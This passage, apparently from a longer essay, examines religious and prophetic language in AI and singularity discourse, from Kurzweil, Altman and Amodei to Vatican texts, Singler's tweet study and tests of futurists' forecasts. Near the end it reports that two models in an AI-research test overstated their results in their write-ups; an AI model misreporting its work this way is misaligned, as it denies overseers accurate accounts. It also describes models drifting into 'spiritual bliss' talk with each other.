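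Levandowski, like Vinge and Dyson, defines a god by how intelligent it is. Someone could accept his whole forecast and say "very intelligent machine" instead of "god". The forecast also does not explain why anyone should worship the machine. People do not worship chess programs, even though these programs have beaten every human player for years.

Some commentators wondered whether the church was a joke or a way to avoid tax, though the tax explanation fits its accounts badly. Levandowski took no salary as its leader, and when he closed it in 2021 he gave all its money, about $170,000, to the legal fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, so the church had probably not been very active. Levandowski reopened it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a "spiritual connection" with AI through it.

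Other groups also use religious language sincerely. In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler mentions the Turing Church, founded by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, as another new religious movement concerned with AI.

### Kurzweil's vocabulary in 2024

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in June 2024, nineteen years after *The Singularity Is Near*. He kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, but changed the subtitle from *When Humans Transcend Biology* to *When We Merge with AI*. He had already predicted a merger in the first book, but he had used "transcend" broadly enough to apply it to snowflakes. "Merge" is more definite, because a doctor could check whether someone's brain is connected to a computer.

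He also added evidence about people's lives, which the earlier book had lacked. The 2005 book had many graphs of computing power but none that measured love. The 2024 book has a long chapter of statistics on how human life has improved, including figures on literacy and poverty, though these don't bear on the idea of a conscious universe.

Kurzweil explains in the new book that "singularity" is a metaphor and that nothing will literally become infinite. He chose the word because people with our present intelligence cannot comprehend such a great change, though he expects them to improve their minds fast enough to keep up. Similarly, in 2005 he said that looking past the horizon was difficult but not impossible.

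He still talked about the experience itself in the old way. In an interview in June 2024, the month the book came out, he said the singularity would expand our consciousness "in ways we can barely imagine" and compared this to a deaf person hearing "the most exquisite symphony for the first time". Bostrom's posthuman also uses music to explain its bliss, but neither comparison shows that the experience will be pleasant. People who gain hearing through an implant often find the first sounds harsh.

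In the 2024 book, Cassandra replaces Molly as the character who questions Kurzweil. She is named after the prophetess in Greek myth who foretold the truth but whom nobody believed. Becca Rothfeld wrote in *The Washington Post* that Kurzweil's prophecies read at times like passages from messianic religious texts, a description he has always resisted.

### Past the event horizon, with lakes

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted in June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the black-hole imagery of earlier singularity writing but almost none of its spiritual language. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but remarked that life so far was much less weird than one would expect. People still died of disease and could not easily go to space. He thought that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, though he expected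 the decade to be wildly different from any before it.

Altman says that living through the singularity will probably feel "impressive but manageable". In his account, new abilities amaze people for a while, then become routine, and then everyone demands them. An event horizon fits this description well, since a traveller can cross a very large one without noticing.

The rest of Altman's imagery does not fit a black hole. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical to someone looking ahead and flat to someone looking back. This is true of exponential curves, so they have no special point that could serve as a horizon. People in 1925 could have said the same about their own position. Near the end he also writes that most of the path ahead is "now lit", but the singularity at the centre of a black hole sends no light to a traveller falling towards it.

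Altman does say that we can hardly imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. Huxley had made a similar comparison with Peking man to suggest how different the new existence would be. Altman uses the farmer to make the opposite point, that people in a strange future will find their work important and satisfying, as we do.

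Proudfoot's complaint about indescribable bliss hardly applies to Altman's essay. He promises abundance, faster science and better things to buy, all in ordinary words, though he is vague when he says that with enough intelligence and energy, and good government, we could in theory have anything else. Only the last line sounds religious. It has the form of a blessing, although it is unusual for a blessing to ask that something be uneventful: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

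### The word "singularity" in 2026

Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are at the foothills of the singularity. He told Semafor afterwards that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include the line, and that for him the term "means the era that we're in". He used the image again at Stanford University, where he said he expected people to realise in ten years that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now" (McDowell, 2026).

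The word "foothills" suggests a long climb towards something visible, which is nearly the opposite of a horizon. Hassabis's definition also makes it hard for his statement to be false. If the singularity is whatever era we are in, anyone can say it has arrived without knowing anything about machine intelligence.

Altman's statements are harder to reconcile. In June 2025 he said that humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that we were now in the singularity and that he had waited for it all his life, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said on another podcast that we were on the eve of it. The last two statements conflict, so he was presumably using "singularity" loosely or for different things.

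Journalists who reported these remarks also disagreed about what "singularity" meant. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, which is Good's idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, defines it as the point where AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, which is closer to Vinge's. By the first definition, there was a good case in 2026 that the singularity had begun, since AI was already helping to build better AI. But Axios pointed out that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres.

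In the December interview, Altman treated Vinge's limit on prediction as a reason for policy. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he wanted to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand the future and predict it well. He added that things we cannot understand may also be harder to control. Stanciuc reports that Altman called himself a natural-born accelerationist, someone who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and that he regretted reaching this conclusion.

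Vinge had thought competition would make a future beyond our understanding unavoidable, but Altman hoped people could agree to stop short of it. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their reasons included freedom, individual agency and human control. A believer who longs to meet a mind beyond comprehension would be unlikely to ask for such limits.

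### Amodei's objection to prophecy

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", according to Axios. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned against thinking about the risks of AI "in a quasi-religious way". He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had made a backlash inevitable.

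In a footnote, Amodei applies the same standard to optimists. He had written in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that people should not think of AI's benefits as a prophecy of salvation. He now adds that "prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom" are both unhelpful for confronting the real world. In the newer essay he also describes the danger from AI as a serious challenge to civilisation, and he thinks the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

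Amodei uses solemn language himself. He calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and says that our survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul". These are figures of speech, and "spirit" and "soul" add nothing to the "character" and "determination" he lists in the same sentence. "Inevitable", however, is a claim about the world. Geraci counted the belief that nobody can stop the change among the marks of apocalyptic thinking, but Amodei gives a political argument for it. He says that companies and countries that stopped would be overtaken by others that did not. A critic could answer this by showing how governments might enforce an agreement.

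He also lists ways he could be wrong, which prophets do not usually do. For example, AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. He is less guarded in his hope, and ends by saying that humanity has a way of finding the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute. There is some evidence for this, but it is biased because it comes only from survivors.

Reporters can also add religious language where the speaker has used none. In August 2025 the National Catholic Reporter carried an Associated Press article that described some chief executives and theorists as expecting "a kind of technological apocalypse" that would begin a new age of human evolution. The article then quoted *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei predicts the defeat of most diseases, the end of poverty for billions of people and a renaissance of liberal democracy. These are enormous promises, but none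 of them requires religious language. The religious language is in the title, which Amodei took from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan.

### Replies from religious writers

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence", according to its full title. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the rights of workers in the new industrial economy, and the Vatican released it ten days later. After his election in 2025, Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of that earlier letter. His choice of date placed AI among the social questions on which popes have long taught, such as wages and factory work, rather than with teaching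 about the end of the world.

The Vatican had dealt with the worship of machines more directly in *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It warns that replacing God with something people have made is idolatry. It says AI may tempt people more than older idols did because AI can speak, or at least seems to, unlike the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. It adds that anyone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, which made it.

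Catholics use the word "idolatry" literally. Secular critics who call futurism a religion usually mean that its followers believe too easily, whereas the Vatican objects to what they put their faith in, not to faith itself. DeLashmutt made a similar argument in 2006.

Protestant and other Christian writers have compared AI with magic and with pagan worship. Singler quotes the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who likens AI to the enchanted broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which floods the house by doing exactly what Mickey Mouse tells it to do. In this comparison, the machine has no evil will, and the danger comes from a beginner who dreams of power. The ethicist Michael Morelli fears that if people never ask who is behind chatbots and other everyday technology, they will treat these tools like the altar "to an unknown god" that St Paul found in Athens.

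Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, used the Bible to attack people who want to slow AI down. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ returns. Thiel is a Christian and takes this prophecy seriously. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he argued that such a figure would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering a world government as the remedy. He thought that an Antichrist of our time would want to stop science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, who does not believe in God, as people of this type.

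Muslim and Buddhist examples show that religious people need not see technology as a rival. Aisha Musa, a scholar of Islam, wrote in 2009 about what the Qur'an implies for people who hope to live for centuries. The Qur'an says that Noah stayed among his people for 950 years, so a very long life does not conflict with the text. It also says that every soul will taste death, so a Muslim could welcome most of what Kurzweil hopes for from medicine and still reject the promise of living forever.

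In 2019 the Buddhist temple Kōdai-ji in Kyoto installed a robot called Mindar, which represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion, and preaches on the Heart Sutra. One of the temple's priests said that the robot would never die and could go on learning, but did not suggest that worshippers could do the same. This fits Geraci's older material from Japan, where people gave robots religious meaning without hoping to transfer their minds into them.

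### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Most people who use religious words about AI are neither executives nor theologians. Singler studied the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people post when software has brought them luck. She found 181 tweets using it from September 2014 to October 2019 and sorted them by hand into seven types. Some came from people whose videos or games had found an unexpectedly large audience, some from listeners pleased with the music Spotify had chosen for them, and some from people who depend on an app for work. Many people gave no reason for saying they had been blessed. Some played openly on religion, with praying hands, altars and "algorithm gods", and some complained that the blessing had not come.

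The most popular tweet came from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, in March 2018. He reported that a Lyft driver had told him, "I've been blessed by the algorithm." Coleman had an eerie feeling that this would become a common way to describe a day. Replies to the tweet and repeats of it account for the peak in Singler's data and for some of the posts in later months.

Singler suggests that drivers may feel the algorithm has a will of its own because they cannot see how it assigns jobs. Drivers cannot predict their next job, but engineers at the company could explain how the program chooses it, so the algorithm is at the bottom of the scale from unpredictable to indescribable.

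Singler's sample of tweets shows that the expression exists and how people use it, but not how common such thinking is, because she searched for the religious phrase and would have missed everyone who wrote "I got lucky with the app". She says herself that the phrase is not common by any measure. It is also hard to tell from a tweet how seriously the writer means it. Singler is probably right that parody, metaphor and real claims about how the world works blend into one another, but one user liked the phrase because it was like "peace be with you" in non-religious language. Interviews with the writers would help more than a larger collection of tweets.

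The study matters to a debate about disenchantment, the sociologist Max Weber's idea that science and bureaucracy gradually drive magic and mystery out of people's view of the world. Singler thinks the tweets show religious ways of thinking continuing despite new technology. Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, reads her as arguing that religious metaphors disprove disenchantment. Metaphors alone could not do that, because people can use religious language without thinking religiously, as when they say "bless you" after a sneeze.

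Singler is more persuasive when she criticises other scholars who say that AI now fills a space God used to occupy. She objects that this treats religion only as a response to need, when people also take up religious ideas because they find them beautiful, grew up with them, or see them spreading online. The tweets she studied fit her explanation better than they fit a need for God, since many of the writers seem to be joking.

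### Gebru, Torres and Thelot

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published an article about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a modern movement named after the cosmism of Fedorov and his Russian successors, and rationalism is the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

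Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a perfected posthuman future, which drives the race to build machines with general intelligence. They trace this vision to early twentieth-century eugenics. Huxley is an important link for them because he promoted the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They conclude that engineers should build systems that have a defined purpose and that others can test, instead of trying to build something like a god.

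In 2023, Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, who had wanted believers to join the transhumanist movement, answered an earlier version of the thesis. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out transhumanists on the political left. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal.

Some of the groups do overlap. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all argued about the singularity on the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. But they disagreed about whether it was likely, predictable or good, which supports the critics who object to grouping them together. Many effective altruists give their money to prevent malaria and have no wish to be uploaded. The descent from Huxley shows where a word came from, but showing that eugenics still shapes what an AI company does would require evidence about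 its present decisions.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) finds the same six parts in religious prophecies of the end of the world and in talk about superintelligence: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity might perish, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the trials are unemployment and upheaval, and the rescuer is the researcher who solves the alignment problem, making an AI's goals match human values. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

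Geraci had mainly compared apocalyptic texts with the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil. Thelot extends the comparison to fears, where the fit is poorer. Thelot writes that in both the apocalyptic and the AI story, paradise cannot arrive without a cataclysm. But optimists such as Altman expect paradise without a cataclysm, while pessimists expect a cataclysm with nothing after it and are trying to prevent it. Thelot's own summary of the pessimists' scenario ends with the machine destroying us all. The six parts of the pattern appear only when one combines the two groups' views into one story. The pattern is also very broad, since Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second.

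Thelot's better argument is about who would benefit. Prophecies of the end usually separate the saved from the rest, and Thelot asks who could afford to upload a mind or leave the planet. Facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces, and hiring software shuts out disabled applicants, which is reason to worry about whose interests more powerful systems would serve. Altman said in 2025 that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. Whether OpenAI is acting on this is a separate question from whether its employees have a religion.

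### Mystical talk from language models

Language models have learned from enormous amounts of text, including scripture, science fiction and books about the singularity, and they can mix all of these. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) examines two long conversations with Claude. In the wilder of the two, Claude combined terms related to digital technology, popular culture and the singularity with ideas from many traditions, including Judaism, Hinduism, Taoism, Gnosticism and modern paganism. At one point it produced the phrase "an eternal autodidactic autophagy of the absolute", which is hard to put into plain words. The image is the ouroboros, an Egyptian symbol of a snake that swallows its own tail.

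The study stresses that the human interviewer contributed a good deal to this. People who ask a model about the end of the world in an excited tone tend to get excited answers. Two conversations with one model also cannot show what models do in general.

In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with little or no instruction. They usually began with philosophy and moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity. In many of the conversations, they then switched to Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. The models seldom mentioned gods, and their themes were closer to Buddhism than to the Book of Revelation. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists ways in which AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control,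 and cites the pages on this behaviour as an example of "obsessions".

Models from several companies have turned to spiritual language in long conversations with each other. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge sorted each such conversation into one of six phases. The last two were spiritual or meditative agreement and "symbolic compression", in which symbols replace sentences. Four models, one each from Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and did not leave them. Other conversations never reached them.

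A likely explanation is that each model replies to the other's last message, so a slight tendency towards warmth or wonder grows with every exchange. If so, the outcome depends on how a company has trained its model to talk as well as on the text the model was trained on. Such a dialogue is not evidence that the models feel bliss, because their training text includes many descriptions of mystical experience, and a person who had read as many could write the same dialogue without feeling anything.

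The judge in the 2026 experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four language models that drifted into spiritual talk. Human readers might have distinguished friendly philosophy from mysticism differently.

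## What religious language does to the credibility of forecasts

Proudfoot accused futurists of relying on faith, and Thelot attributed warnings about AI to ancient anxieties. If critics like these are right about where the forecasts come from, a reader may wonder whether the forecasts are less likely to come true. Whether religious language makes people trust a forecast less is a separate question. An audience may judge a forecast by its presentation, dismissing a sound one because it resembles a sermon or believing a poor one because it includes graphs.

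### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and the dream does not count against it. Similarly, even if Moravec took the idea of uploading from the Book of Revelation, uploading might still work.

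The origin of a belief matters when it shows that the person would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were. A father who says his daughter's band will be famous would probably say so even if the band were terrible. His opinion is almost no evidence of whether the band is good or bad, so we have to listen to the band ourselves.

A forecast that comes from wishful thinking may still be correct. David Brin expected a singularity because the alternative was too awful to accept, which gives no one else a reason to expect one or to rule one out. A critic who shows that a forecaster is afraid of death has given readers a reason to disregard the forecaster's opinion, but still has to address the data.

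### How much the words should count

Religious language could still be a weak sign of a poor forecast, if people who write that way tend to be less careful. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 out of 100 forecasts will come true, and that 15 of those 30 use religious language, as do 42 of the 70 that will fail. A forecast that uses religious language would then have about a 26% chance of coming true, compared with 30% for forecasts overall.

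| | Will come true | Will fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious language | 15 | 42 | 57 |
| Plain language | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 57 forecasts with religious language, 15 come true (about 26%). A reader who initially gives a forecast a 30% chance should therefore lower that to 26% if it uses words like "heaven" and "transcendence", and raise it to about 35% if it uses plain language. Religious language would have to be about four times as common in failed forecasts as in successful ones to lower the chance to 10%. A critic who believes it is would need to collect a large number of old forecasts and count how many of each kind use religious language.

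Even the drop to 26% applies only if the reader knows nothing else about the forecast. The language is a clue to how carefully the forecaster worked, and it is much less useful once someone has checked the work. It may also be relevant to one part of a forecast and not another, since a writer who gets carried away about posthuman bliss may still have measured the price of computer chips correctly.

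### Just in time to be saved

The suspicion that futurists are afraid of dying leads to a testable prediction. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict wonderful technologies for the latest date at which they will still be alive to enjoy them. He named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading, and found that every predicted date matched the year in which the person would turn seventy. Kelly says the data no longer exist.

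Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, had gathered 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. In 55 cases it was possible to estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law were true, most of the dates would fall close to the forecaster's expected death, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it.

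This test would miss some wishful thinking, because a person who is afraid of dying would be even happier to see AI arrive next year. AI Impacts looked instead at whether older forecasters expected AI sooner. If people aimed for their own old age, a thirty-year-old would say fifty years and a seventy-year-old would say ten, so age and predicted waiting time would be strongly negatively correlated. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost none.

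Both results count against the idea that fear of death determines when people predict human-level AI will arrive. They are weaker evidence about predictions of immortality. AI Impacts points out that a machine as clever as a person would not by itself save anybody's life, whereas uploading might. The law could therefore still hold for uploading, the topic on which futurists also use the most religious language.

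Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, with 34 of the 95 predicted dates falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A forecaster who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important and is unlikely to be proved wrong before retirement. This is an ordinary professional temptation and has nothing to do with religion. In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin was still joking in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

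Another of Armstrong and Sotala's findings, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again. The share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years was 54% among researchers working on general AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

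Enthusiasm might explain why general AI researchers sounded like futurists, but people who already think a technology is close are also more likely to work on it. Each group was also small.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason to distrust all the dates. They distinguished grind, steady work that managers can schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. They took its age as a hint that a solution was not close. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, fourteen years after they wrote. This supports their main point that forecasts of insight need very wide margins of error.

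### Kurzweil marks his own work

Kurzweil has made so many dated predictions that readers can judge him by his record rather than his vocabulary. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009, 2019 and 2029 in some detail. In his October 2010 essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed all 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. In another count, he scored himself 102 out of 108.

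Other people rated Kurzweil's forecasts much lower. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Another group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated them separately. Later, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way.

| Who scored | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
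|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

The software engineer Dan Luu was harsher and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Scores as far apart as 7% and 86% show that Kurzweil's predictions leave room for argument. In February 2005, for example, he told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, because they would be small enough to fit into clothes and would write images directly onto the retina. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complained that he could call himself technically correct because he had not meant that all computers would vanish, even though everyone could still see a computer on the desk. Believers often reinterpret failed prophecies in this way, but so do secular forecasters such as economists.

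The scores also depend on how one counts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil earned a point for predicting that local roads would change little. Many of his other predictions depend on the same trend in computer chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Nobody knows what score an ordinary well-informed person would have got. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, because the predictions were specific and could be wrong in many ways.

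The 2019 predictions were least accurate about virtual reality. All the volunteers who rated them agreed that five were false, including one that people would be unable to tell a projected visitor from one who was in the room. They gave the best marks to the prediction that an underclass would still exist, followed by the prediction that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Kurzweil also expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which he had not predicted.

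These failures have little to do with religion, since Kurzweil made his wrong predictions about roads and goggles in ordinary technical language. But his record gives a reason to discount his certainty, because he scored his predictions about twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did. The volunteers came through Less Wrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, so they were hardly hostile to the subject. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

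### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, that a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029, has not yet been settled. In *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), he set out the rules of a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Each of three judges questions the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece, which makes the test much stricter than a short chat.

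In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that Kurzweil was standing by his date of around 2029 for human-level AI. By then many others expected similar dates. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question about Kurzweil's bet on Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can enter a probability. In October 2025 users gave him an 85% chance of winning. In July 2026 the site's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a weaker kind of general AI was September 2027.

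These figures are a problem for critics who explain Kurzweil's dates by his beliefs. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, Sarosiek (2025) argues that his confidence in 2029 and 2045 comes from a metaphysical conviction, and that his law of accelerating returns has become "a doctrine of faith". She may be right about his state of mind, but someone can arrive at a date near 2029 without believing that the universe will wake up, as many Metaculus users presumably have. Some of them may have picked up the date from Kurzweil, so their agreement is not completely independent. Sarosiek also wrote that models such as GPT and Gemini lack common sense, which was a weak objection by the end of 2026.

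Winning the bet would settle less than Kurzweil and Kapor expected in 2002. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge University, AI researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. A machine could pass by imitating people well and still be unable to do many people's jobs, or fail by answering too quickly even if it were better at mathematics than anyone alive.

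### Belief in the singularity as fideism

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argue that belief in a singularity within a century is fideism, which means believing something important with little or no evidence. They examine what evidence people have for this belief, rather than comparing the singularity with heaven or looking for borrowed images. Their paper, which appeared in the same collection as Proudfoot's chapter, is the most formal attempt to show that believers in the singularity rely on faith.

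"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" starts by describing claims it calls weighty, unseen and temporally removed. Such a claim would change how sensible people live if it were true, concerns things nobody can see, and is about the distant past or future. The paper gives the resurrection of Christ and the singularity as examples, but stresses that it is not calling the singularity supernatural.

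They then borrow a scale of evidence from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It has nine levels, of which the upper five matter here.

| Level | Example or meaning |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | There is a coffee cup in front of you |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | What an American jury needs to convict someone of murder |
| Probable | Better reason to bet for it than against it |
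| Counterbalanced | No better reason to bet either way |

On their account, a person can believe a weighty, unseen claim in only three ways. A rationalist has a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist has seen the thing. A fideist believes even though every argument for the claim has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so whether belief in one is rationalist or fideist depends on the argument for it. They use Chalmers's version of Good's argument, which has three premises: humans will create AI, any such AI will create AI+, and AI+ will create AI++.

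The conclusion that there will be AI++ follows from these premises, so Bringsjord and colleagues attack the premises, mainly the first. They say that premise is not certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. This supposition is not contradictory, and if it were true, no ordinary computer would ever match a person. They think the premise is also open to reasonable doubt, because some researchers, including Selmer Bringsjord, have defended this view of the mind at book length.

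They also argue that the first premise is neither evident nor even probable. In 2012 a bright toddler could easily outdo any machine in conversation. No computer could take a standard mathematical description of a simple function and write a program to compute it, which beginners learn to do in their first programming class. Computers had become enormously fast but still could not solve problems as a mediocre novice can. The three admit that this "isn't much of an argument" and add another, that believers cannot say how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. A machine that plays better chess would not serve as an example, because it may only be faster.

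They finish by saying that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity will not happen. They have friends who hold religious beliefs without evidence, and they do not tell these friends that the beliefs are false. People who commit the genetic fallacy miss this distinction between a belief held without evidence and a false belief.

Their demand for an account of superhuman intelligence is too strict, because they want believers to name functions that a superhuman machine could compute and a human could not. All general-purpose computers can compute the same functions given enough time and memory, and so, in principle, can a patient child with a pencil and unlimited paper. By this standard, Einstein would be no more intelligent than the child, and no improvement in software could count as greater intelligence.

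In another respect, their scale is too generous to believers. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 70% chance of being true and each later premise a 70% chance given the ones before it. Each of the three premises is then probable, but the conclusion has a chance of only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Each premise needs a chance of almost 80% before the conclusion becomes more likely than not. A believer can therefore meet the test for rationalism and still believe something that is probably false.

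The collection's editors printed two commentaries after the chapter. In one, Vinge wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. He argued that planners usually cannot prove anything, so they imagine several scenarios and watch for signs of each. They have not committed to believing in any of the scenarios, so they cannot be fideists about them. Vinge did not mind a little fideism in entrepreneurs, since without it we would have fewer failures but would also lose or delay many inventions.

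Vinge also answered the demand to explain superhuman intelligence. He said a machine that could pass Turing's test would be a reasonably clear target, and the same machine running much faster would be superhuman in a weak sense. When it came to writing programs from mathematical descriptions, he replied "Tell me more!" and thought computers of 2012 could probably do it about as well as people. He observed that people tend to call a milestone trivial once a machine has passed it.

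The futurist Michael Anissimov attacked the suggestion that minds can do more than computers. He saw no evidence for it and thought people believed it because they wanted humans to be special, as earlier generations had wanted humans to be separate from the animals. This explanation is another genetic argument and does not refute their belief. His appeal to decades of brain research is more relevant.

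### The same premises in December 2026

The evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues gave against the first premise no longer holds. AI systems now routinely write programs from mathematical descriptions. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Toddlers no longer outperform AI in conversation, and more than a billion people use it.

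AI has also gone far beyond novices in formal subjects. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof. Fast search of the kind a chess program does is not enough to explain this result. A method for playing perfect chess has long existed and needs only a faster machine, but nobody had such a method for this proof.

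The first premise is therefore at least probable, and someone who believes it in 2026 is not a fideist. Like the premise that the sun will rise tomorrow, it is not certain in Chisholm's sense, because it can be denied without contradiction.

AI is not yet better than people at everything. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best AI system managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

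The second premise has some support, because AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, as Kurzweil has overstated his. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

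Nobody can yet test the third premise, which concerns what machines far more capable than us would build. Anyone confident of it in 2026 is relying on an extrapolation, and that confidence should be judged by how good the extrapolation is.

### Objections that leave religion out

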